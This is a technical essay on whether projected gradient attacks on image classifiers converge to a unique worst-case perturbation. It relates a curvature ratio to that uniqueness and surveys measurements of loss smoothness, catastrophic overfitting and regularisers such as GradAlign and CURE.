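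The curvature ratio expresses the condition as a single number:

r = βε/G

Let r = βε/G, where G is the length of the gradient at the clean image, ε is the budget, and β is the smoothness constant within the budget. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so it changes by at most βε between the clean image and any allowed point. If r = 0.2, the gradient at every allowed point differs from the clean gradient by at most a fifth of the clean gradient's length. Halving the budget at least halves r, so if β is finite and the clean gradient isn't zero, we can make r as small as we like by shrinking the budget. Measurements are needed to tell whether r is small at the budgets in common use.

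### One maximum on a small ball

L(δ) is the loss at x + δ, and g is its gradient at δ = 0. The perturbation δ is restricted to an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The derivation ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

The first step is to show that the gradient never vanishes. It starts with length G and can change by at most βε, so everywhere in the ball

‖∇L(δ)‖ ≥ G − βε = (1 − r)G

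This is positive whenever r is below 1. An attack can then always gain by moving, unless the edge of the ball stops it, so every maximum lies on the edge. At such a maximum δ*, moving sideways along the sphere must not raise the loss, which means that the gradient points straight outwards:

∇L(δ*) = λδ*

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it measures how hard the loss pushes against the budget. Since δ* has length ε, the previous inequality gives

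λ = ‖∇L(δ*)‖/ε ≥ (G − βε)/ε = β(1 − r)/r

The right-hand side is greater than β exactly when r is below 1/2.

Now subtract a quadratic penalty with the same multiplier:

H(δ) = L(δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖²

The loss curves upwards by at most β in any direction, and the penalty takes away λ. H therefore curves downwards everywhere by at least λ − β. Such a function is called strongly concave, and it has a single peak. The gradient of H is ∇L(δ) − λδ, which is zero at δ*, so the peak is at δ*. For any other allowed δ,

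L(δ) = H(δ) + (λ/2)‖δ‖² < H(δ*) + (λ/2)ε² = L(δ*)

So any point that satisfies the conditions for a maximum has a higher loss than every other allowed point, which means there is only one such point.

The same facts also bound the angle between δ* and g. The gradient at δ* points along δ* and differs from g by at most rG, so the sine of the angle is at most r. The cosine is therefore at least √(1 − r²), which is 0.995 at r = 0.1, 0.954 at r = 0.3 and 0.866 at the threshold. If two runs both converge, the cosine between their perturbations is 1.

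The result predates adversarial attacks. Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, proved it for minimisation when the radius is less than ‖f′(a)‖/(2L), where a is the centre of the ball and L is the smoothness constant. In the notation used here, that is r < 1/2. He used a different proof, which shows that a smooth map sends a small enough ball to a convex set, because a ball is round enough for its image to stay convex when the map is nearly linear.

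Balashov, Polyak and Tremba (2019), in *Gradient Projection and Conditional Gradient Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Minimization*, find that under the same condition the surface of the ball has only two stationary points, the maximum and the minimum. They also prove a version that doesn't use the gradient at the centre. For attacks, this means that if a run ends at a stationary point on the sphere where the gradient is longer than βε, that point is the only global maximum. An evaluator with a trustworthy bound on β could apply this test to the result of a single run.

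Below the threshold, loss agreement and direction agreement come together. Since H has curvature of at least λ − β, a perturbation on the sphere that has cosine c with δ* must fall short of the maximum loss by at least

(1 − 2r)(1 − c)Gε

The product Gε is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts. At r = 0.1, a run that ends within 0.01Gε of the highest loss must have a cosine of at least 0.98 with δ*. If two runs end on the sphere at right angles to each other, at least one has a cosine of at most 0.71 with δ*, and its loss is at least 0.23Gε below the highest loss. A ball with r this small cannot have two maxima 90° apart, like those Mądry and colleagues found on the ℓ∞ box.

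### Why the step size then matters little

Consider the plain form of projected gradient ascent, which moves by α times the gradient and then projects back onto the ball. The smoothness bound and the geometry of projection give a minimum rise for each step:

L(δₜ₊₁) − L(δₜ) ≥ (1/α − β/2)‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖²

For any α up to 1/β, the bracket is at least β/2, so the loss rises every time the attack moves. The loss is bounded on the ball, so the moves shrink towards zero. A run can converge only to a point that the projected step leaves unchanged. When r is below 1/2, the only such point is δ*, so all runs converge to it wherever they start.

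The usual ℓ2 version of PGD divides the gradient by its length, so its step size is a distance. The gradient is never shorter than (1 − r)G, which makes a normalised step of α equivalent to a plain step of at most α/((1 − r)G). This stays within the safe limit of 1/β as long as

α ≤ ε(1 − r)/r

Below the threshold, the right-hand side is greater than ε, so an attacker can use any step size up to the whole budget and still reach the same point. At r = 0.1, even a step of nine times the budget reaches it.

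At the other extreme is an attack with an unlimited step. It computes the gradient at the current point and jumps to the place on the sphere that lies in that direction from the clean image:

δₜ₊₁ = ε∇L(δₜ)/‖∇L(δₜ)‖

Suppose that two runs are a distance D apart. Their gradients differ by at most βD, and both are at least (1 − r)G long. Rescaling both gradients to length ε leaves them at most βεD/((1 − r)G) apart, so

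new distance ≤ r/(1 − r) × old distance

When r is below 1/2, this factor is below 1 and the map is a contraction, so any two runs get closer at every step. At r = 0.1, each step divides the distance between them by at least nine. At r = 0.3, the factor is 3/7, and ten steps divide the distance by more than 4,000. Polyak proved the same rate and remarked that the method is odd because each step starts from the centre of the ball, not from the current point. Balashov and colleagues identify it as a full-step version of the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the objective with its linear approximation, and warn that it diverges in general.

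Finite steps larger than 1/β need a separate argument. If a plain step has size α = cε/G, the first step from the clean image has length c times the budget before projection. The reasoning for unlimited steps gives a contraction factor of (1 + cr)/(c(1 − r) − 1), which is below 1 when c exceeds 2/(1 − 2r). The climbing argument works for any α below 2/β, or c below 2/r. When r is less than 1/3, these ranges overlap, so every fixed step size leads to δ*.

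All of this applies to attacks that have run until they converge. With normalised steps of ε/100, an attack that starts on the opposite side of the ball from the loss maximum may need 200 steps to cross it.

### What happens above the threshold

The simplest failure involves only one pixel, with loss f(δ) = δ + 10δ² and a budget of 0.1. The gradient is 1 + 20δ, so G = 1, β = 20 and r = 2. The gradient is zero at δ = −0.05. Runs that start to the right of this point climb to δ = 0.1, where f is 0.2, while those that start to the left climb to δ = −0.1, where f is 0. With uniform random starts, a quarter of the runs reach the lower maximum.

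Changing the step size would not help those runs, because the gradient points left at every step. Restarts would help, because the chance that five independent runs all fail is about one in a thousand. Starting at the clean image would also have worked, since the gradient there points towards the better end.

Any one-pixel quadratic of this kind has a second, worse maximum when r exceeds 1, and a fraction (1 − 1/r)/2 of uniformly random starts lead to it. In the earlier example, δ² + δ/2, r is 4 and the fraction is 3/8. The fraction approaches 1/2 as r grows.

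With more pixels, trouble can begin as soon as r passes 1/2. Take a disc of radius 1 and the loss

L(δ) = δ₂ + (r/2)(δ₁² − δ₂²)

The clean gradient has length 1 and points along the second axis, and the curvature ratio is r. On the edge of the disc, the loss depends only on δ₂ and equals δ₂ − rδ₂² + r/2. For r up to 1/2, the loss is largest at δ₂ = 1, in the direction of the clean gradient. For larger r, it is largest at δ₂ = 1/(2r). Two points on the edge have this value of δ₂, one on each side of the clean gradient, and their losses are equal. At r ≈ 0.71, the two points are 90° apart.

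The high-dimensional version is more striking. Replace δ₁² with the sum of the squares of all the coordinates except δ₂. The maxima now form a continuous ring around the clean gradient. Each run keeps the sideways direction in which it happened to start, and random sideways directions are nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of them. Two runs therefore end with identical losses and a cosine of about 1/(4r²):

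| Curvature ratio r | Cosine between two runs |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 |

This loss is a quadratic, about as smooth as a curved function can be, and restarts would never find a better value. Real losses don't have this symmetry, so the table illustrates a possibility and is not a prediction about image classifiers.

Large-step methods can fail in a worse way, by getting stuck at a stationary point that isn't even a local optimum. Balashov and colleagues construct an example with r above 1 in which the unlimited-step method jumps from one side of the ball to such a point and stays there.

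However, a high ratio doesn't prove that runs will disagree, and it can be badly misleading for confident classifiers. Suppose a two-class classifier's score for the correct class, measured in log-odds, is a linear function of the image. The score is 5 at the clean image, and the budget is large enough to move it by 6 either way. The cross-entropy loss is almost flat at the clean image and curves sharply near the decision boundary, which gives r ≈ 224. Yet all runs that take normalised steps go to the same point, because the score decreases in the same direction everywhere.

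Applying an increasing function to the loss can change the ratio r, but it leaves the maxima in the same places and the gradient pointing the same way, so an attack with normalised or sign steps follows exactly the same path. In this example, the log-odds of a wrong label are a linear objective, with r = 0. If r is high on the cross-entropy, it is worth measuring it on the log-odds too before drawing any conclusion about the attacks.

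### Sign steps on a box

Under an ℓ∞ budget, two perpendicular maxima can exist however small r is. Let two pixels each range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L(δ) = δ₁ + 0.005δ₂²

Here r is only 0.01. This loss has a single maximum on a disc, at (1, 0), but two on the square, at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The loss is 1.005 at both, and their directions from the origin are at right angles. The second pixel adds only 0.005 to the loss, but it affects the direction as much as the first does.

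The box behaves differently from the ball because its sides are flat. On a sphere, a sideways move gives up some outward progress, and below the threshold it gives up more than the curvature can add. On a side of the box, a sideways move gives up no outward progress, so even the slightest upward curvature pushes a pixel into one corner or another. Polyak noted that his convexity result needs a ball that is round in this strong sense. *An extension of the Polyak convexity principle with application to nonconvex optimization* (Uderzo, 2017) extended the result to a wider class of rounded sets, but this class excludes any set with a boundary point midway between two other points of the set. The box has many such points. A ball also has them after the pixel limits of 0 and 1 have sliced parts off it, which is why the ℓ2 derivation ignored those limits.

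A weaker result holds for individual pixels. Suppose that, at every point in the run, the loss rises as one colour channel of one pixel gets brighter. Each sign step then moves the channel by α towards the upper edge of its range, which is at most 2ε away, and the projection stops it at that edge. A channel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout the run therefore ends at the same edge from any starting value, as long as the number of steps times α is at least 2ε.

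With a budget of 8/255, each of these channels has to move at most 16/255 to reach the correct edge. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, which is always enough. Ten steps of 1/255 cover only 10/255, which is enough for 62.5% of these channels if the start is uniformly random. The other 37.5% stop short of the edge, between 2/255 and 8/255 from the clean value on the correct side.

Stopping short affects the loss more than the direction. If no channel's gradient ever changes sign, the perturbations from two of these short runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, but on a linear loss each raises the loss by only 86% of the maximum possible amount.

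Smoothness limits how much of the gradient can change sign within the box. A corner of the box is at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the clean image, so the gradient can change by at most βε√d between the clean image and any point in the box. To reverse sign, a channel's gradient must change by at least its original size. At any one point in the box, the reversed channels therefore account for at most a share (βε√d/G)² of the clean gradient's squared length. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so this bound is about (55βε/G)².

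Even when this larger ratio is 0.1, the guarantee for directions is weak. The reversed channels then account for at most 1% of the gradient's squared length, but there can be many of them. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the weakest 27% of channels make up that 1%. If these channels end at random edges while all the others agree, the cosine between two runs is about 0.73, even though the weak channels account for less than 6% of the rise that the linear approximation predicts.

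If the gradient is concentrated in fewer channels, the two kinds of agreement differ more. Suppose 20% of the channels provide 98% of the predicted rise and always end at the same edge, while the other 80% end at random edges. Two runs then have a cosine of about 0.2, but their predicted rises can't differ by more than 4% of the total. Cosine similarity counts every channel at an edge equally, however little it affects the classifier. Weighting each channel by the size of its clean gradient would show whether runs agree on the channels that affect the classifier most.

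### Which neural networks meet the conditions?

The closest result for trained networks replaces the fixed budget with a penalty. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker change the image by any amount but charge for the distance. In the notation above, the attack maximises

L(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

When γ is greater than β, this objective is strongly concave for the same reason as H was, so gradient ascent with suitable steps reaches its only maximum from any starting point. The attacker controls the size of the perturbation only indirectly, since a larger γ makes it smaller. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals γδ. The norm of that gradient is at least G − β‖δ‖, so the norm of the perturbation is at least G/(γ + β). As γ decreases towards β, this lower bound approaches G/(2β), the radius at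 which Polyak's guarantee ends. The penalised attack can therefore have a unique solution for perturbations somewhat larger than that guarantee covers.

Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST against this attack and found the penalised objective strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty, which allows larger perturbations, it was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of them. These figures are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the network was trained against this kind of attack and used ELU units, whose slope changes continuously. The suggested check also computes second derivatives only at the training images, so it can miss stronger curvature nearby.

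The method doesn't carry over to ℓ∞ either. Sinha and colleagues point out that a penalty on the largest change to any entry doesn't add downward curvature in every direction. If one pixel has already changed by the largest amount, the others can move within that range without changing the penalty, which corresponds to moving along a flat side of the ℓ∞ box.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses PGD itself, with a hard ℓ2 budget. The network has one hidden layer of softplus units, which compute log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its weights are random, as at the start of training, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. The paper proves that, for a small enough budget and step size, PGD with high probability gets close to a local maximum on the sphere that bounds the allowed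 perturbations, in a number of steps proportional to 1/α².

That alone wouldn't make runs agree, since the loss can have many local maxima on a sphere. But Deng and colleagues also informally state a theorem that, below some budget, there is only one local maximum on the sphere. The reasoning resembles the r < 1/2 argument. As the budget shrinks, the gradients at all allowed points become almost parallel, and a maximum on the sphere must line up with the gradient at that point.

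The assumptions are demanding. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d^2.5, which for CIFAR-10 is about 520 million before constant factors. The output must also stay a minimum distance from the label everywhere in the ball. This is reasonable for random weights, but training is meant to remove that distance. Deng and colleagues expect attacks to slow down as the loss approaches zero and its gradient shrinks. In an experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, they started PGD near the worst points on the sphere. PGD escaped easily after a few epochs of adversarial training, but with much more difficulty after many.

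Random networks can also be so close to linear that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with one output, whose sign is the predicted class. The input has dimension d and is scaled to length √d, so a perturbation of length 1 is comparatively small. As long as the number of hidden units is neither too small nor exponentially large in d, one gradient step of roughly constant length very probably changes the predicted class.

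Their explanation can be expressed as a curvature ratio. The output has moderate size and a gradient of length about 1. For smooth units, they expect the curvature to be at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even at some distance from the input. With a budget of about 1, the ratio r is also at most about 1/√d. For d = 3,072 that is 0.018 if we ignore the constants and logarithms, which would be far below the threshold, so runs that follow this output under an ℓ2 budget should agree almost perfectly.

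Training can undo this near-linearity, though. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a network fairly robust to single gradient steps while attacks with many steps still succeed, so one step at the clean image becomes a poor guide to the best perturbation. Their theorem is good evidence that high dimension alone doesn't create a rugged landscape, but it is weak evidence about the networks whose robustness people want to measure.

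### What ReLU kinks change

The gradient jumps whenever a ReLU unit switches on or off, so a ReLU network generally has no finite β. The ratio r is then undefined, and the proof of a unique maximum fails. Polyak cites a counterexample by Ioffe showing that his convexity result can fail even for a continuous gradient, if the gradient can change arbitrarily fast.

In a wide network, each jump in the gradient may be tiny. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, switching one of k hidden units changes the gradient by about 1/√k, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. The total change over the budget depends on how many units switch. For d = 3,072, they show that a given perturbation of length 1 has at most about a 7% chance of switching a given unit. They use this bound to prove that the gradient still changes little over the relevant distance, so a single gradient step also works on these ReLU networks.

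We can keep most of the ℓ2 argument in the same way, by bounding how far the gradient gets from the clean gradient instead of how fast it changes. Suppose the two differ by at most κG anywhere in the ball, for some κ below 1. Every maximum then lies on the sphere and within an angle of arcsin κ of the clean gradient, so the cosine between any two maxima is at least 1 − 2κ². This is 0.98 for κ = 0.1 and 0.82 for κ = 0.3. At κ = 0.1, the losses at two maxima can differ by at most about 2.5% of Gε. Kinks may create extra maxima, but the maxima can't be widely scattered unless the gradient also turns far from its clean direction.

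On a ball, the loss δ₂ + 0.1|δ₁| has a crease at δ₁ = 0, where its slope in the δ₁ direction jumps from −0.1 to 0.1. It has two equally high maxima, one on each side of the crease, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.98. Reducing the coefficient 0.1 brings the maxima closer together, but they stay separate as long as it is positive.

If we reverse the crease, the loss becomes δ₂ − 0.1|δ₁|, with a single maximum on the ridge at δ₁ = 0. Each gradient sends the unlimited-step method across the ridge, so it jumps back and forth forever between two points with losses about 1.5% below the maximum. Smaller steps get closer to the ridge, so on ReLU networks the step size can have a slight effect even when the gradient hardly changes direction.

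No argument of this kind can cover every ReLU network. Sinha and colleagues, building on earlier work on network verification, prove that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for some of them. A fast method that worked on all such networks would also solve many other problems thought to be intractable. PGD takes a modest number of steps that each take little compute, so unless those problems can also be solved quickly, there are ReLU networks on which it misses the worst perturbation. The proof relies on specially constructed weights, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier to attack.

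## How smooth is the loss around real images?

At commonly used budgets, the loss of an ordinary image classifier is much too curved to guarantee that attacks agree. Adversarial training makes the loss several times smoother, but the curvature ratio r is still above the threshold of 1/2, according to the available figures. Even so, the gradients of adversarially trained networks point in nearly the same direction at nearby images. Since PGD usually ignores the gradient's length, direction affects its path more than r does.

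### Three measurements

Where the loss has second derivatives, the smoothness constant β is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H anywhere within the budget. For CIFAR-10, H has 3,072 rows and columns, so computing it in full is expensive. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead estimate its product with a vector z from two gradients a short distance apart:

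Hz ≈ (∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)) / h

Repeating the product and rescaling the vector each time turns z towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The distance h matters for ReLU networks because their class scores are linear in the pixels between kinks, so the exact Hessian contains only the curvature that the softmax and the logarithm add. A finite h also captures the jumps in the gradient at the kinks, which an attack will encounter.

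The eigenvalue alone is hard to interpret, because doubling the loss doubles it without changing where the maxima are. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, reports generally smaller top eigenvalues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images after training with its proposed loss, but shorter gradients could account for some of that. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide by the length of the gradient g:

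C = ‖H‖ / ‖g‖

Multiplying C by an ℓ2 budget ε gives a low estimate of r, because β accounts for curvature throughout the ball, while C measures it only at the clean image. C is also more stable than the gradients and Hessians used to compute it. On an ordinary network, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while C differed by only 2.5%.

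Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀg| over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

On an ℓ2 ball, this error is at most βε²/2, so r is at least 2γ/(Gε). Finding the maximum error requires a separate attack (Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD), and a weak attack would make the loss look more linear than it is.

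Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare gradient directions. Their gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

over images x and random points η in the ℓ∞ box. If the cosine is c, the two gradients differ by at least √(1 − c²) times the length of the clean gradient. That is 31% for a cosine of 0.95 and 77% for a cosine of 0.64.

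*SORA* links this cosine to the Hessian. For a short step of size α in direction v,

1 − cos ≈ (α²/2)‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv/‖g‖

and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. Curvature along the gradient makes the gradient longer or shorter without turning it, so it doesn't lower the cosine.

Random noise can also miss sharp curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large. If only one were large, a random step would typically have a component of about 1/55 of its length along that eigenvector, and the gradient would change by only about 1/55 as much as it would for a step of the same size along the eigenvector. A high cosine under random noise is therefore weaker evidence of smoothness than a high cosine along the direction an attack takes.

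### What loss plots can show

Many papers plot the loss over a two-dimensional plane through an image. Qin and colleagues do this for one CIFAR-10 test image, with an adversarial perturbation along one axis and a random direction along the other. The surface is jagged after adversarial training with one-step attacks and much smoother after training with eight-step attacks.

Such a plot can show that a loss is rough, because one clear fold is enough, but it can't show that a loss is smooth. The random axis is especially uninformative. If a single direction has all the curvature, the loss along a random axis typically has about 1/3,072 of it. Ripples finer than the spacing between the plotted points don't appear, and the choice of vertical scale can make the same surface look steep or flat. Plots are most useful for comparing two networks on the same image with the same axes and scale, though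 that image may be unusual.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an image can move before a network's response differs from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or in cosine. It tested seven encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Along random directions, the median distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1/255 per colour channel. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels. Along the direction to which the features are most sensitive, the response passed this 10% threshold before 0.1 grey levels for at least 90% of images.

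A budget of 8/255 is therefore at least 25 times the median distance over which these encoders are close to linear. However, that distance was measured on features, while an attack follows the loss. The features' response could also weaken along a direction that remains the best one to follow.

The same experiments show that theory about random networks can't fully explain trained ones. In untrained CIFAR-10 networks, the near-linear distance shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth, but after training it hardly depended on depth.

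*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared gradients of the loss at images and at slightly noisy copies. With noise of 1/255, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.98 and 1.00 for adversarially trained models. The ResNet-50 figure implies that the gradient changes by at least 77% of its length over a very short distance, so r exceeds 1/2 even for an ℓ2 budget just large enough to allow that noise.

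*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar contrast over 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, it compares the loss at a random point between two noisy copies with the weighted average of the losses at those copies. The squared difference was about a hundred times smaller for robust networks than for non-robust ones, so the difference in loss itself was roughly ten times smaller.

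Comparing one-step and multi-step attacks is a more practical test of linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial images. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 38.0% under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap shrank from about 38 points to 4, so a single gradient had become a fairly good guide to how the loss changes within the budget.

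### Is r below 1/2?

Srinivas and colleagues provide the best figures for estimating r, from ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. The table multiplies their average C by an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the same budget they used for adversarial training. "Low-curvature" is their own design, which limits the curvature and slope of each layer. CURE is a curvature penalty from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Network | Gradient length | C | Estimated r | Accuracy under PGD |
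|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 27 | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 7.0 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 2.5 | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 12 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 6.4 | 64.7% |

All of these estimates are well above 1/2. For the adversarially trained network, r would fall to 1/2 at a budget of about 0.008, less than a tenth of the budget used in its training. Some images may have ratios much smaller than these averages. These networks also replace ReLU with a very sharp softplus, so some of the curvature may come from tiny bends that would barely affect an attack with larger steps.

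The softmax also contributes to r, even in a two-class network whose log-odds are linear in the image. If the log-odds have a gradient of length W and p is the probability of the correct label, the loss has a gradient of length (1 − p)W and a curvature of p(1 − p)W². The ratio of curvature to gradient length, C, is pW, so the estimate of r is pWε.

The product Wε is the largest shift in the log-odds that the attack can cause. When p is 0.9, an attack needs a shift of 2.2 to change the label, so r must be at least about 2. On this simple network, an attack can succeed with an estimated r below 1/2 only if p is below about 0.68. A low ratio on the cross-entropy therefore nearly rules out fooling a confident classifier of this kind.

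Adversarial training seems to leave mostly this less troublesome kind of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. In the linear log-odds example it would be 1. This could explain how adversarially trained networks have both a ratio of 6 and gradient cosines near 1, because the strongest curvature changes the gradient's length much more than its direction. Measuring r on the log-odds would test this explanation, but none of these papers reports that measurement.

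### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is close to a natural experiment on smoothness, because the loss quickly becomes strongly curved during training while the architecture, data and perturbation budget stay the same. It mostly affects adversarial training with one-step attacks, which researchers use because multi-step attacks multiply the computation needed for training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 against FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, the gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped sharply. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so FGSM's single step had found nearly as high a loss as PGD's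 multiple steps.

FGSM fails because the loss no longer keeps rising in the direction of its step. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that FGSM training without a random start reached a point where the perturbations lowered the loss on average. *SORA* found that an overfitted network made many errors when FGSM moved each pixel by 2/255 but few when it moved them by 6/255. If the loss were linear, the larger step in the same direction would have raised it more.

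Qin and colleagues measured the linearity error γ for Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained against attacks with different numbers of steps, again at 8/255. Networks trained with one or two steps had a γ on the order of 10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under the strongest attack they used. With four or more steps, γ was on the order of 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. An error of 10 makes the linear approximation useless, since a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 for the correct label. They measured γ on training images, so it may be larger on test images.

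#### The collapse in slow motion

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and ten-step PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

Finer measurements show that the directions diverge before robustness collapses. In Pan's runs, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell sharply. In *SORA*, the gradients before and after the attack step began to lose alignment about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. This order fits the view that curvature causes the failure.

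Andriushchenko and Flammarion found more direct evidence by reproducing the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They couldn't identify the filters responsible in deep networks.

Catastrophic overfitting also changes how much the number of steps matters. After the collapse, Pan's network had up to 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps broke it. Part of the reason may be that three steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value.

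#### What the healthy network implies about restarts

FGSM without a random start is deterministic, so if two PGD runs each have a cosine of 0.82 with its perturbation, as before the collapse, they must have a cosine of at least 0.34 with each other. This is well above the near-zero cosines that Mądry and colleagues found between runs, even on adversarially trained networks.

The two results may be compatible, because the networks differ and many pixels in the 2017 runs may have stayed near their random starting values. But within the same network, agreement between one-step and ten-step attacks fell from substantial to none as the gradients became inconsistent. This is good evidence that smoothness affects agreement in direction, but weaker evidence about agreement in loss, since PGD succeeds almost everywhere after the collapse.

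### Keeping the loss smooth during training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevent the collapse with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

The penalty is small when the gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the box are parallel. With this penalty, one-step training avoided catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255. Training takes about three times as long because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

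Adding noise takes less computation, but there are competing explanations of why it works. An earlier method started FGSM from a random point in the box, took a step of 1.25ε and clipped the result to the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. The average change per entry drops to about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts, but 36.4% with the full step. All three figures use early stopping. At a budget of 10/255, the random start left the network with 0% robust accuracy.

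de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that stronger noise works better. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each entry, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and skips the clipping. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at large budgets and matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy at a third of the cost. Plots of its loss surface also look undistorted, like those for GradAlign.

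This result is a problem for the explanation based on short perturbations. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, a typical entry in N-FGSM changes by √(4/3 + 1) × ε, or about 1.5ε, far more than the 0.9ε of the earlier method. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that noise effectively averages the loss over nearby images, which makes the loss smoother and a large step safer. This accounts better for N-FGSM, although they proposed it for the earlier method, which still fails at larger budgets.

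The variety of training points may matter too. A network trained only on perturbations of one size can have a low loss at that distance but a high loss between the image and that distance, as the *SORA* results at 2/255 and 6/255 suggest. Strong noise makes this less likely, as does *SORA*'s method, which draws random step sizes and adapts their range to the measured alignment. But variety isn't always necessary. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every PGD perturbation to a corner of the box during training, robust accuracy stayed at about 50%.

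Pan keeps the attack unchanged and intervenes on the weights. The method keeps a moving average of the weights and resets the network to it when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by about 70% or more. Training loss under a one-step attack can therefore stay low and barely change even when the input landscape has become rough.

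### Are smoother networks more robust, or only easier to attack well?

A smoother loss lets attacks that use little compute come closer to the best available result. Whether smoothness also makes the network more robust depends on how the gradient's length changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the connection by penalising curvature without training on adversarial images. Their method, CURE, takes an ordinary trained network and adds the penalty

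‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. After 20 epochs, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 36.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 0.0%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. On a larger network, an attack that uses no gradients was slightly less successful than PGD, which suggests that the penalty had not merely hidden the adversarial perturbations from gradient-based attacks.

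In the networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained, CURE lowered curvature but also more than halved the gradient's length, and the shorter gradient seems to matter most. Their low-curvature network has almost the same C as the adversarially trained one, 70 against 64, but its gradients are nearly three times as long. Its accuracy under attack is 39.7%, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary network and 64.7% for the adversarially trained one. A network trained with a gradient penalty has a higher C, 89, yet its accuracy under attack is 61.1%. Reducing relative curvature as well adds only about two points.

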